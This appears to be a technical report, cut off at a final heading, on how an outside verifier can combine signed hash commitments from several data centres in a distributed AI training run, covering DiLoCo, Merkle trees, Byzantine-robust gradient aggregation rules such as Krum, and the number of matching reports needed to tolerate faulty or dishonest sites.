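# Combining hash commitments from several AI training sites when some may be faulty or dishonest

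## Training at several sites and what each site reports

Developers of large AI models increasingly spread one training run over several data centres. An outside party checking whether the run went as declared cannot easily inspect every centre, and the companies that own the model have good reason not to hand it over. Each centre can instead send that party a hash, a short cryptographic fingerprint, of what it computed. Combining hash commitments means using these fingerprints to judge the run as a whole, even though some centres may have faulty hardware or a motive to lie.

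Very little research addresses this task directly. The relevant results come from distributed computing (how computers agree when some misbehave), work on verifiable training (how a developer can show what it trained and on what data), and proposals for checking international agreements on AI. Even verifying training at a single data centre is a new area of research. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, lists assurance of training as a direction for future research, a step beyond assurance of models already in use.

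### When sites hold the same weights

A model consists of weights, often billions of numbers, which training adjusts in small steps. In one step the machine runs the model on a batch of training examples, measures the error and computes a gradient, which gives for every weight the direction in which a small change would raise the error, and how steeply. An optimizer then shifts the weights the other way. Most optimizers also carry a memory of earlier gradients from step to step, the optimizer state, and the next weights depend on it. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, a method for certifying training runs, therefore write a step as

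$$f(\theta_i, s_i, d_i) = (\theta_{i+1}, s_{i+1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $s$ for the optimizer state and $d$ for the batch of data. Anyone who holds all three inputs and the exact program can in principle repeat the step.

The standard way to share this work is data-parallel training. Every site keeps a full copy of the weights but takes a different share of the batch, so every site computes a different gradient. The sites then perform an all-reduce, an exchange that combines the gradients and leaves every participant with the same average. Each site applies that average to its own copy. The copies started equal and received the same update, so they remain equal. The design of *NeMo-DCR* (2026), a system for passing on freshly updated weights during training, relies on this: because the copies "stay bitwise identical", only one of them has to check any given weight for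 changes. (Identical to the last bit is a demanding standard, since processors can add the same numbers in a different order and round differently. The developers behind the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) had to enforce determinism across all their computation and communication operations to get matching results from repeated steps.)

Machine-learning papers call each of these copies a replica. In the fault-tolerance literature, a replica is a machine that performs the same computation on the same inputs as another. Data-parallel sites mostly don't do that, because they process different data, though they end up with the same weights. A verifier should therefore expect honest sites to report equal hashes of their weights but different hashes of their local gradients.

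Exchanging gradients at every step is expensive over long distances. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, gives a requirement of 198 gigabits per second for a simulated data-parallel run across eight data centres. Low-communication methods cut this by letting sites train alone for a while. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced the best-known one. All $k$ sites start a round from the same weights $\theta^{(t-1)}$. Each trains by itself for $H$ steps on its own data and arrives at its own weights $\theta_i^{(t)}$. The sites then average how far each of them moved, and a second, "outer" optimizer applies the average to the shared weights:

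$$\Delta^{(t)} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(\theta^{(t-1)} - \theta_i^{(t)}\right), \qquad \theta^{(t)} = \mathrm{OuterOpt}\left(\theta^{(t-1)}, \Delta^{(t)}\right).$$

Every site receives $\theta^{(t)}$ and begins the next round. A synchronisation is the moment when all sites move to the same new weights. With eight sites and $H = 500$, Douillard and colleagues matched the quality of fully synchronous training while communicating 500 times less.

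Under DiLoCo, the sites' weights match just after a synchronisation and differ, by design, during the hundreds of local steps that follow. Their optimizer states never return to a match, because each site keeps its own from round to round, according to *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025). If a verifier asked for a hash of everything a site saves to disk, every honest site would therefore report a different hash.

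*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest version, which drops the rule that every site waits for all the others, so that a run can continue when some sites are slow or down. A central program, the syncer, holds the global weights in fragments (24 in the experiments). When a fragment is due for merging, the syncer waits for versions from at least $K$ sites, where $K$ was usually 1, allows a short grace period for slower sites, and merges the versions it has received. It then broadcasts the merged fragment, and each site overwrites that part of its own weights while the other parts continue to diverge between sites. In simulations with heavy hardware failure, this kept 88% of the machines' time useful, compared with 58% for data-parallel training that can drop broken machines and continue with fewer.

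Two honest sites may never hold the same complete set of weights, so a verifier that compared whole-model hashes would flag every site. Connected sites do receive identical copies of each fragment from the syncer, so they could report hashes of fragments on arrival. This is an inference from the paper's algorithm, as the paper covers hardware failure and not verification. The syncer also records an "event tape" of which sites contributed to each merge, how much each counted and when each site applied each update, which makes it possible to reproduce the run bit for bit. A verifier of an asynchronous run would probably need a commitment to the tape as well as to the weights.

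Models have already been trained across several sites. Douillard reports that Google trained a model of 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. That run had one owner, but the newsletter issue *ImportAI 449* (Import AI, 2026) describes one that did not. It reports that about 20 distinct peers, each with eight B200 processors, trained Covenant-72B together, and that software scored the updates they submitted and chose whose would count in each round.

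### Hashes, signatures, trees and chains

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, or 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives an unrecognisably different one. A good hash function is collision-resistant, meaning nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same hash. Collision resistance is an unproven assumption about computing power, which Liu and Sharma make outright, as almost everyone does.

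Equal hashes therefore mean equal weights, for practical purposes. If the hashes don't match, something differs, but the hashes don't show whether it is one bit or the entire model. Developers already use hashes this way. When machines around the world jointly trained the model *INTELLECT-2* (2025), each machine that downloaded new weights computed their SHA-256 hash and discarded the file if the hash didn't match a reference value from the training machines.

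The weights of a model with 405 billion parameters fill about 810 gigabytes, and hashing them from end to end would delay training. The system in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) cuts each block of numbers into chunks, hashes the chunks in parallel on the training processors, and then hashes the list of chunk hashes. The result depends on the chunk size and order, so all sites have to agree on a layout beforehand. If their layouts differ, honest sites with equal weights will report different hashes.

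A site can sign a hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that hash. A signed hash works as a commitment to a piece of data. It doesn't reveal the data, but the sender cannot later swap the data unnoticed. If outsiders could guess the data, as with a short document, the sender must mix in a secret random number before hashing. A model's 405 billion weights are too many to guess, so they don't need this step. A signature doesn't prove which data centre a hash came from, because a company that holds the keys of three data centres can sign for all three from one place.

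Often a verifier wants to check one small part of something large. A Merkle tree makes that cheap. Suppose a site cuts its weights into four chunks, $c_0$ to $c_3$, and writes $H$ for the hash function:

```
                  root = H(h01, h23)
                 /                  \
        h01 = H(h0, h1)        h23 = H(h2, h3)
          /        \             /        \
   h0 = H(c0)  h1 = H(c1)  h2 = H(c2)  h3 = H(c3)
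```

The site publishes only the root. If the verifier later asks for chunk $c_2$, the site sends the chunk with its membership path, $h_3$ and $h_{01}$. The verifier hashes $c_2$ to get $h_2$, combines it with $h_3$ to get $h_{23}$, combines $h_{01}$ with $h_{23}$, and checks the result against the published root. A false chunk would fail this check unless the site had found a collision. With $n$ chunks, the path has $\log_2 n$ hashes, or about 20 for a million chunks. *OVIG* (2026), a protocol for checking training by partial re-execution, also includes each chunk's position number in its leaf, which ties the chunk to its place.

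In *SciCheck* (2026), the trainer hashes the saved states from each pass through the data into a Merkle tree and records the root before a random draw selects which stretches of the run the verifier will repeat. The membership paths then show that the trainer has supplied the states it committed to rather than better-looking substitutes.

A hash chain fixes the order of events. Each new link hashes the previous link together with the new record, $c_t = H(c_{t-1} \,\|\, r_t)$, where $\|$ joins the two end to end. If a site alters record 40 after sending the verifier link 500, every link from 40 onward changes, including the one the verifier holds. Liu and Sharma's certificate is a signed chain with one record per training step. Each record commits to the batch of data and to the weights and optimizer state before and after the step. A site's training log is a chain of this kind, with commitments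 to gradients and messages where the verifier needs them.

All of these tools protect records only after they are made, so a site can still hash invented numbers. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which proposes a similar ledger for valuing training data, acknowledges that the ledger establishes the integrity of the record but does not prove that the computation was correct.

### Sites, operators and the verifier

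In this report, a site is one data centre or separately run cluster that takes part in a training run and reports on it. An operator is the company or state that controls one or more sites. The verifier receives the reports and judges whether the run was as declared. It might be a regulator, a treaty body or a rival government, and it normally sees only commitments. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft on verification between hostile states, describes this arrangement. The inspected party keeps the underlying data, and the verifier gets signed hashes that it can later challenge.

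Computer scientists call any departure from the agreed protocol a Byzantine fault, after a thought experiment about Byzantine generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. The term covers a random memory error, a crash, a misconfigured program and a coordinated lie. Grouping these together simplifies proofs, because a method that tolerates the worst liar also tolerates a broken chip, but it is much less useful to a verifier who has to decide whether to accuse someone. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* points out that a failed hash check does not show whether the cause was an evasion attempt, a bit flipped by a cosmic ray or a mistake in the checking software, so a cheat can pass off a detected violation as a malfunction.

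Results about Byzantine faults nearly always start from a fault bound $f$, the largest number of the $n$ sites that may be faulty at the same time. The verifier assumes the value of $f$ rather than measuring it. A guarantee that rests on $f = 2$ does not apply if three sites are faulty at once.

### Open problem OP-12

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) describes a system for checking large training runs without seeing the model. The developer commits in advance to the initial weights, the dataset and a description of the training procedure. During the run, it publishes Merkle roots of intermediate results, six for every layer of the network at every step, linked in a hash chain. An auditor then picks steps at random, and the developer answers with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that the computation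 followed the description and that reveals nothing else. Because the developer could still invent a consistent set of commitments for a computation that never took place, the paper proposes adding an independent witness. In its stronger form, the witness is a network tap that belongs to the auditor and hashes the traffic between machines.

They expect a working prototype to take about 36 months and to add less than a tenth to the cost of training. But the design doesn't yet cover runs that span several data centres, a gap they list as OP-12, "Multi-site training verification", among thirteen open problems.

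OP-12 is four sentences long. It starts from the observation that the design needs an auditor-controlled observation point on every link between machines, whereas real multi-site runs divide control of those links among different parties. It asks how the protocol should adapt to that, and names four sub-problems:

- keeping Merkle commitments consistent across several observation points
- coping with clocks that disagree and with links of different speeds
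- "Byzantine-robust aggregation of per-site hashes"
- aligning incentives when organisations share a training run

The third matters most directly to a verifier holding hashes from several sites, and OP-12 leaves it undefined. It does not specify how to combine the hashes, how many sites may be faulty, or whether to count faults by site or by operator. OP-12 also has no measurable target, unlike some other entries on the list (OP-4's is to make a particular calculation deterministic with under 5% overhead), and it is not among the three problems on the critical path. The paper describes multi-site training as an addition to its design, not a redesign. That seems plausible for the commitments, since each site could keep its own chain. It seems optimistic for the network witness, because the assumption that one auditor has access to everything fails at the links between sites.

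### Seven sites, one mismatch

Suppose seven sites train one model using the 2023 form of DiLoCo. Operator A runs sites 1, 2 and 3, operator B runs sites 4 and 5, and operator C runs sites 6 and 7. After each synchronisation, every site hashes its weights in an agreed layout, signs the hash together with the synchronisation number, and sends it to a single verifier. The verifier receives seven 32-byte hashes and seven signatures, but no weights, training data or recording of the traffic between sites. At each of the first 499 synchronisations, the seven hashes match. At synchronisation 500, sites 1 to 6 report one hash and site 7 reports another.

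Because the hash function is collision resistant, the reports show that sites 1 to 6 hashed the same bytes and site 7 hashed different ones, but not why. Site 7 may have a faulty chip that changed a single weight, or it may have missed part of the exchange, loaded a different version of the software, or begun an undeclared training run. Sites 1 to 6 could also all be wrong, through a shared bug or by agreement. An agreement would have to include all three operators, and C would have to let its site 6 contradict its site 7, which is unlikely but not impossible. The six matching signatures are also not independent, since three of them come from operator A. If A is dishonest, all three of its sites could become faulty at once.

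The 499 matches are also weaker evidence than they look. If site 3 had put a false update into the average at synchronisation 200, the formula above would have carried it into every site's weights, and all seven sites would have reported the same hash of the corrupted weights.

The verifier could accept the other six hashes and disregard site 7's, reject the synchronisation, or demand more evidence, in which case it must decide from whom. What can it conclude from the seven hashes alone?

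## What it can mean to combine hashes

The seven hashes alone show little more than that site 7 differs from the rest. Whether the verifier could learn more by "aggregating" them, the term used in OP-12, depends on what the word means, and it could mean at least three operations. These have no standard names, so we will call them bundling, comparing and relating.

Bundling puts all seven hashes under one Merkle root. Once the verifier has published the root for synchronisation 500, nobody can change a report unnoticed. Operator C can later prove what site 7 reported by showing at most three other hashes, which helps in a dispute over who reported what. But the root itself doesn't show whether the reports agreed. It is a 32-byte value whether all seven hashes are equal or one differs.

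Comparing takes entries that should be the same at every honest site and counts how many are identical. In the example the count is six to one. (How large a count is enough depends on how many sites may be faulty.)

Relating hashes means checking whether entries from different sites are consistent. If site 3 logs the hash of a message it sent to site 5, site 5 should have logged the same hash for the message it received. This can expose problems that a count of weight hashes misses, but the sites have to log more than their weights. The verifier in the example can't do this, because each site sends it only one hash per synchronisation.

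### Averaging rules that tolerate bad gradients

In machine learning, "Byzantine-robust aggregation" usually means rules for averaging gradients that limit the harm a few bad ones can do. A reader who searches the literature for OP-12's wording will mostly find these rules, but they don't help with hashes.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, began with a proof that ordinary averaging has no resistance at all. Suppose a server combines the vectors $V_1, \dots, V_n$ from $n$ workers as $\sum_i \lambda_i V_i$, with no $\lambda_i$ equal to zero. A worker who knows the other vectors and wants the result to be $U$ sends

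$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\,U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_n}\,V_i,$$

and the combination comes out as exactly $U$. For instance, if four honest workers report 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 for one coordinate of the gradient, a fifth worker who wants the average to be 50 sends 246.

The fifth worker can also distort the mean more crudely, by sending 100. The mean of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 100 is 20.8, but the median is 1.0, and would still be 1.0 if the worker had sent a million. A gradient has one coordinate per weight, and the coordinate-wise median takes the median of each coordinate separately. The trimmed mean removes a fraction $\beta$ of the values at the top and the same fraction at the bottom of each coordinate, then averages the rest. With $\beta = 1/5$ it drops 0.9 and 100, and returns about 1.03. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018)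 showed that, for both rules, the error from faulty machines stays bounded and grows in proportion to their share of the total if the problem is strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped). Training a large neural network is not a problem of this kind. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) points out that, under weaker assumptions about the gradients, the error of both rules can exceed the best achievable by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ coordinates. For a model with 12 billion weights, that factor is about 110,000.

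Blanchard and colleagues proposed a rule called Krum, which picks one of the submitted vectors whole. An obvious way to do that would be to pick the vector with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, but two colluding workers can defeat it. Add a sixth worker to the five above and let it send 496. The mean of all six values is now exactly 100, the mean always minimises total squared distance, and so the rule picks the attacker's 100. Krum avoids this by scoring each vector only against its nearest neighbours:

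$$s(i) = \sum_{i \to j}\left\lVert V_i - V_j\right\rVert^2,$$

where the sum runs over the $n-f-2$ vectors closest to $V_i$. The vector with the lowest score wins. For the original five numbers and $f = 1$, each value counts its two nearest neighbours. Either 1.0 scores 0.01, while 0.9 and 1.1 score 0.02 each and 100 scores about 19,600, so Krum returns 1.0.

The original proof needs $2f + 2 < n$, which for seven workers allows two faulty ones. Later work improved on this. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) changed one step and got to $f < n/2$, the best possible, or three out of seven. Its proof also covers MultiKrum, a variant that averages several of the best-scoring vectors and that practitioners tend to prefer. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, later worked out how far wrong each of the two rules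 can go. They measure a rule $F$ by its worst case,

$$\kappa^\star(F) = \sup \frac{\left\lVert F(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \bar{x}_S\right\rVert^2}{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\left\lVert x_i - \bar{x}_S\right\rVert^2},$$

where $S$ is the set of $n-f$ honest workers and $\bar{x}_S$ is their average. In words, it is the squared error of the rule's output divided by the honest workers' own spread. Putting $n = 7$ and $f = 2$ into their formulas gives a $\kappa^\star$ between 1.5 and 9.7 for Krum, and between 2.7 and 7.1 for MultiKrum when it averages five vectors. (*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) had an upper bound for Krum that works out at 10.) No rule can get below 0.67. So even the best rule leaves some error, and the error grows as the honest workers disagree more among themselves.

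If the honest vectors are all equal, their spread is zero and the ratio has no useful value. Bareilles and colleagues exclude this case as "degenerate" and of little interest, since the $n-f$ equal vectors form a majority and any reasonable rule should output their common value. But this case arises whenever honest sites report the same weights after a synchronisation. The theory of robust averaging offers almost nothing here beyond "take the majority", which relies on the assumption that most sites are honest.

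### Why a hash has no median

All of these rules depend on how close values are to each other. The median needs an order in which 1.1 is closer to 1.0 than 100 is, and Krum needs distances. Cryptographic hash functions are designed to preserve neither the order of their inputs nor the distances between them, because otherwise their outputs would leak information about the inputs.

One can see this with SHA-256. Write the numbers 1, 2, 3, 5 and 100 as plain text, hash each one, and sort the results as if they were ordinary numbers:

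| Input | First eight digits of the hash (base 16) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 4e074085 |
| 1 | 6b86b273 |
| 100 | ad573668 |
| 2 | d4735e3a |
| 5 | ef2d127d |

The median of the five hashes is the hash of 100, the outlier. That is an accident of these inputs, because a hash's position in the sorted list gives no information about the number behind it. An average of the hashes would be worse, because it would almost certainly match no report, and nobody could find weights that hash to it.

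Counting the bits in which two hashes differ doesn't help either. The 256-bit hashes of two different inputs differ in about 128 bits, whether the inputs differ by one rounding error or have nothing in common, so only a distance of zero is informative. Krum would still give a sensible result for the seven reports in the running example. With $f = 2$, it scores each hash by the distances to its three nearest neighbours. The six equal hashes score zero, site 7's hash gets a large score, and Krum returns the hash that six sites share. Counting identical hashes gives the same answer with less work.

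Ordinary hashes can only be compared for equality. Fingerprints designed to preserve some notion of distance may help when honest sites produce slightly different numbers, but they give up some of the properties that make a cryptographic hash a good commitment.

### Model quality and evidence

Robust gradient aggregation also serves a different purpose from hash comparison. It protects the quality of the model, whereas comparing hashes gives a verifier evidence about what the sites computed but does not keep a bad gradient out of the average.

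Blanchard and colleagues rejected the classical way to mask faults, which is to have every machine repeat the same work, because it would defeat the purpose of distributing the training. They noted that the machines could instead agree only on which update to apply, but then they would have no way to check that somebody had computed it correctly from real data. Krum works without that check and is designed to keep incorrect updates from doing harm.

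A deviation that doesn't harm the model often still matters to a verifier. Suppose site 3 trains on undeclared data and its gradients fall well within the normal spread. A median or Krum would let them through, which may be the right decision for model quality, but the run still isn't the one the operators declared. Conversely, suppose site 5 honestly trains on text in a rare language and its gradients look unusual. A robust rule might discard them every time, even though site 5 trained exactly as declared.

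An operator can use both methods in one run. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (2021) describes a system for mutually distrustful volunteers in which every participant broadcasts a hash of its gradient. After each step, a shared random draw selects some participants as validators, and each validator recomputes another participant's gradient instead of computing its own. If a validator accuses a participant, everyone else can recompute that gradient too and compare the result with the hash the accused broadcast earlier. The hash ties each participant to one specific result, which the averaging rule can't do. But the design relies on a public dataset that all participants can read in full, whereas in the running example neither the verifier nor the other operators hold site 3's data.

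If the operators replace the plain average with a median or Krum, the verifier has to know, because the shared weights can then no longer be computed from the sum of the sites' updates. Any check based on that sum would raise a false alarm.

### Comparison in existing software

Developers already compare weight hashes, mainly to catch hardware faults and bugs. NVIDIA documents such a check for Megatron-LM, its software for training large language models. According to NVIDIA's *core.utils* reference page, each data-parallel copy computes SHA-1 hashes of all its parameters, collects the other copies' hashes, and tests whether they are equal. NVIDIA's *Megatron-LM to Megatron Bridge Guide* lists the option that sets how often the check runs, `--check-weight-hash-across-dp-replicas-interval`. Its default in NVIDIA's *Training Loop Configuration* is "None", so the check is presumably off unless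 a developer turns it on. The check is slow because the software must first move every parameter from the training processors to the main processor, and NVIDIA advises against running it often.

The result is a single true or false. In the basic form, each copy compares its hashes only with those of copy 0. If the seven sites ran it with site 1 as copy 0, site 7's check would fail and the rest would pass. If site 1 had the faulty chip instead, site 1 would pass and the other six would fail. An optional cross-check compares all copies with one another, and a single mismatch makes the result false. Neither form counts votes or identifies the correct copy. That is enough for debugging, because an engineer will investigate. A verifier would want the individual hashes, with signatures, and a newer hash function than SHA-1, for which researchers produced a collision in 2017.

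The Prime Collective Communications Library also acts on the comparison. It is software for training over the public internet, where machines constantly join and drop out. Each machine submits a hash of its copy of the shared state to a coordinating program, the master (Keiblinger, Sieg and colleagues, 2025, *Prime Collective Communications Library*). The master identifies the outliers and signals them to fetch the correct data from an up-to-date machine. In a run without faults, this step transfers data only after a new machine joins.

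Two features of this design would be wrong for a verifier. First, its hash function is fast and deliberately non-cryptographic, so it will detect accidental differences, but a determined liar could probably construct different weights with the same hash. Second, the repair overwrites the evidence. If site 7 replaces its odd weights with the majority's version at synchronisation 500, training can continue, but the odd weights are lost. A verifier would want site 7 to save a copy of them first.

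Even a perfect match has limited meaning, because equal parameters do not imply that the workers' optimisation was equivalent, as *Silent Inconsistency in Data-Parallel Full Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out.

### Which log entries should agree

A verifier that can see more of each site's training log than the weight hashes needs to know which entries should match across sites. The table sorts the entries for the 2023 form of DiLoCo used in the example. It is inferred from how the algorithm works rather than taken from a source.

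| Relation between honest sites | Entries in the training log | What ordinary hashes allow |
|---|---|---|
| Equal at every site | Weights after a synchronisation; the averaged update that every site applies | Comparing: count identical hashes |
| Matching in pairs | A message, as logged by its sender and by its receiver | Relating: test two hashes for equality |
| Linked by a sum | The sites' local updates and their average | No direct test; the verifier needs the vectors themselves, or special hashes that can be added |
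| Unique to one site | Training data, local gradients, local optimizer state | Bundling: fix the entry now, so that somebody can check it later |

A site's local update belongs in two rows because it should be unique to that site, but all the sites' updates together must produce the average. In step-by-step data-parallel training, local gradients replace local updates, and the optimizer state moves to the top row because every site applies the same gradient to the same state. The top row also assumes that honest sites compute bitwise reproducible results, which takes some effort.

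Extra log entries would help diagnose the problem at site 7. Suppose every site had also logged a hash of the averaged update it received at synchronisation 500. If site 7's hash of the average matches the others but its weights don't, the exchange probably went well and something went wrong inside site 7 afterwards, perhaps when it applied the update. If its hash of the average differs too, the trouble probably started in the exchange, and the pairwise message hashes could narrow it down to one link. This assumes that site 7 logs honestly. A dishonest site can log hashes that point to either fault, although its message hashes also have to match what its neighbours logged.

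In a ring all-reduce, a common way to average the sites' updates, each site adds its numbers to a partial sum it has received and passes the result on, instead of sending its own update to every other site. The sender's and receiver's hashes of that message should match, but for most messages they aren't hashes of any single site's update.

If site 3 sent a false update at synchronisation 200, nothing in the top two rows would have exposed it, since every message would have arrived as sent. The false update belongs in the bottom row, because site 3 would have computed something other than what it declared. A commitment there only preserves the evidence, and somebody has to repeat the computation to expose the false update.

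### Three harder cases

Asynchronous training leaves most of the top row empty. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* deliberately gives up equal weights to keep training uninterrupted, and explains the choice by analogy with a well-known theorem about distributed databases. The verifier can still compare hashes of the merged fragments that the syncer sends out, one version at a time. A match shows that the syncer sent everyone the same bytes, but not that it merged the fragments correctly.

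The sum changes too, because the merge no longer counts all sites equally. The syncer weights each site's fragment by

$$w = c^{\text{tokens}} \times \frac{c^{\text{tokens}}}{c^{\text{steps}}},$$

where $c^{\text{tokens}}$ is the amount of text the site has processed since its last update of that fragment and $c^{\text{steps}}$ is the number of steps it took. The sites report both numbers themselves. This is harmless when one owner runs all of them, but it gives a dishonest site an easy lever, since doubling the claimed tokens quadruples the weight. If seven sites did equal work, each should have a seventh of the total influence, or 14%. If site 3 alone claims to have processed twice as much text in the same number of steps, its share rises to 40%. (That calculation is not in the paper, which deals with broken hardware and not with lies.) So a site's log should commit to these counts, and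 somebody should be able to check them against its commitments to training data.

In pipeline-parallel training, each machine holds only some of the model's layers. It receives intermediate results, called activations, from the previous stage and sends its own to the next, and gradients later flow back the other way. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) explains why robust averaging doesn't work in this setting. Activations from different stages come from different layers, so averaging them would be meaningless. Each stage also needs the previous stage's output before it can start, and an early corruption spreads, so an honest machine at a later stage may appear to be at fault.

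Their alternative is to put trusted verifier nodes between the stages. Each node keeps a running average of the activations and gradients that pass through it and flags machines whose values differ too much from that average. In one test they trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters on 128 machines, with eight machines at each of 16 stages and three of every eight malicious. The system caught 92% of the attackers, about 84% of its accusations were correct, and the model ended up almost as good as one trained without attacks (a loss of 3.831 against 3.821, where lower is better). But in a separate test with a quarter of the machines malicious, it caught none of those that reversed the sign of every gradient they sent, and the final loss was 3.893. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that attacks which escape detection do limited damage. That is reassuring about the quality of the model, but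 much less so if the goal is to know what the machines computed. SENTINEL also has to read the activations and gradients themselves, so a verifier with only hashes couldn't run it.

The table still works for a pipeline, but the groups are smaller. The eight machines at one stage share the same weights and process different batches, so their weight hashes should match each other but not those from other stages. Between stages, the sender's hash of the activations should match the receiver's. If seven sites formed a single pipeline with one stage each, no two would hold the same weights, so the verifier could not compare their weight hashes even if every site were honest. It could only check sent messages against received ones and repeat parts of the computation.

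Sites can also split the weights without forming a pipeline, as developers routinely do inside a data centre. By default, OLMo-core's *Source code for olmo_core.distributed.parallel.data_parallel* keeps one full copy of the model per node (a server with several processors) and divides that copy among the node's processors. If each site holds a full copy, the split makes little difference to the verifier, as long as all sites assemble their hashes in the agreed order. If a copy is split across two sites, the verifier can combine the two hashes into a root for the whole model and compare it with the roots of other copies, or compare the hashes part by part.

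Splitting the model between sites reduces the number of reports on any given weight. Suppose sites 1, 3 and 5 held the first half of the model, sites 2, 4 and 6 held the second half, and site 7 held all of it. The verifier would receive reports from seven sites, but only four of them would cover each half.

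## How many matching reports one verifier needs

Whether four reports are enough depends on how many of the sites that sent them may be faulty. The calculation is simplest with one verifier that everyone trusts, at most $f$ faulty sites, and replicas that are bitwise reproducible, meaning the same computation gives the same bits every time. All honest reports on a value are then equal, and "correct" means the value they share.

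These assumptions are standard in fault-tolerant computing. *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (Schneider, 1990) describes how to replace one server with several copies of the same deterministic program. If the copies start in the same state and process the same requests in the same order, the non-faulty ones produce the same output. Schneider also assumes that each failure affects only one copy.

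### Deriving the three thresholds

Suppose the verifier has $f+1$ reports on the same value. At most $f$ come from faulty sites, so at least one is honest. If all the reports match, they match the honest one, so the value is correct. If any two differ, at least one site is faulty, because honest reports never differ. The verifier doesn't learn which sites are faulty.

With $2f+1$ reports, at least $f+1$ are honest and carry the correct value. A false value can collect at most $f$ reports, so only the correct value reaches $f+1$. With only $2f$ reports, the verifier could see $f$ honest reports and $f$ matching false ones, and could not tell which group was honest. Schneider gives the same threshold of $2f+1$ for Byzantine faults. If sites could only crash and never lie, $f+1$ sites would be enough, and the verifier could accept the first report to arrive.

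So far every report has arrived. But a faulty site may never send one, so the verifier can count on only $n-f$ reports. If it stops waiting at that point, the $f$ missing reports may belong to honest sites with slow links. University of Washington course slides illustrate this with three servers, one of them faulty. The client cannot wait for a silent server that may be the faulty one, but the faulty server may be among the two that answered. In general, up to $f$ of the $n-f$ reports may be lies, which leaves $n-2f$ honest ones, and these must reach $f+1$:

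$$n - 2f \ge f + 1 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n \ge 3f + 1.$$

A verifier of training logs can probably manage with fewer than $3f+1$ sites. If every honest site reports by a known deadline, the verifier can wait until then and needs only $2f+1$ sites. Waiting a day seems acceptable for a run that lasts months. If up to $m$ honest reports may still be missing at the deadline, the same reasoning shows that the number of sites must satisfy $n \ge 2f+m+1$, which becomes $3f+1$ when $m=f$.

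Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance, a well-known protocol from 1999, needs $3f+1$ servers so that they can agree among themselves on the order of requests. A single verifier doesn't have to do this. Even in that protocol, a client accepts a result after $f+1$ replies, according to Virginia Tech course slides.

### The seven sites with two faults

For $f=2$ the thresholds are three, five and seven, so the running example's seven sites just meet the strictest one. At synchronisation 500, six sites reported the same weight hash, though three would have been enough. If at most two sites are faulty, the common hash is correct and site 7 is faulty.

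The verifier could have decided after any five reports. If sites 4 and 5 had lied and the reports from sites 6 and 7 had been late, sites 1, 2 and 3 would still have supplied three matching hashes. In a run with only sites 1 to 5, a verifier that stopped after $n-f=3$ reports might have held two matching lies and one honest report, and a simple majority vote would have accepted the lie. Requiring $f+1$ matches would have made the verifier keep waiting.

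Six matching reports can be wrong only if all six sites are faulty, so the common hash is correct for any $f$ up to five, not only for $f=2$. The verifier could report, without choosing $f$, that either site 7 is faulty or the other six are. This is more informative than "accepted", and it lets readers judge how likely six simultaneous faults are.

The split model from the end of the last section has only four reports on each half, so it tolerates fewer faults. Four reports are enough for $f=1$, even if one never arrives. For $f=2$, they could split two against two, and the verifier would know that something was wrong but not which pair to believe.

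### What agreement on weights shows

Matching hashes of synchronised weights show that the sites applied the same averaged update in the same way, but not where that average came from. Each of the seven sites needs its own copy of the weights to train, so the verifier gets seven replicas without any extra computation. However, they replicate only the small computation in which a site applies the averaged update to the old weights to obtain the new ones.

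For this reason, the comparison would miss a false update from site 3 at synchronisation 200, however many weight hashes matched. Only site 3 computed that update, so the number of replicas for checking it is one, and a single report proves a value only if $f=0$.

In Schneider's terms, site 3 is a client that sends a bad request, which all the servers process faithfully. Schneider treats faulty clients separately and offers two remedies. One is to replicate the client, which in training would mean having several sites compute the same gradient. The other is defensive programming, which would include robust averaging rules such as the median.

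Matching weights don't even prove that the updates were averaged correctly. In a butterfly all-reduce, each site averages one slice of the update vector for all the others. If site 3 returns the same wrong slice to everyone, the weight hashes still match. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* distinguishes gradient attacks, in which a participant sends a false gradient, from aggregation attacks, in which it averages other participants' gradients wrongly.

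Repeating the averaging takes little computation. Averaging seven updates takes about seven operations per weight. By a common rule of thumb, producing one of those updates takes roughly six operations per weight for every token (a word or part of a word). If a site processes a million tokens in each of 500 local steps, that is three billion operations per weight. Duplicate averaging mainly adds traffic, because a second site must receive the same slices.

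*Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that reflects this difference in the computation required. Its participants, called miners, train a model for cryptocurrency rewards. The merging of their weights has built-in redundancy, meant to expose collusion, but the training is not duplicated. Instead, a validator picks a miner at random, reruns part of its work and checks whether the results are similar. The miners don't know when a validator is watching them.

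In proposals for checking international agreements, weight hashes are also only part of the evidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) pairs logged weights with a training transcript, a full record of how the developer says it produced them. Someone must show that this transcript is the only feasible one that produces those weights, for instance by rerunning segments of it.

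### Computing every gradient 2f+1 times

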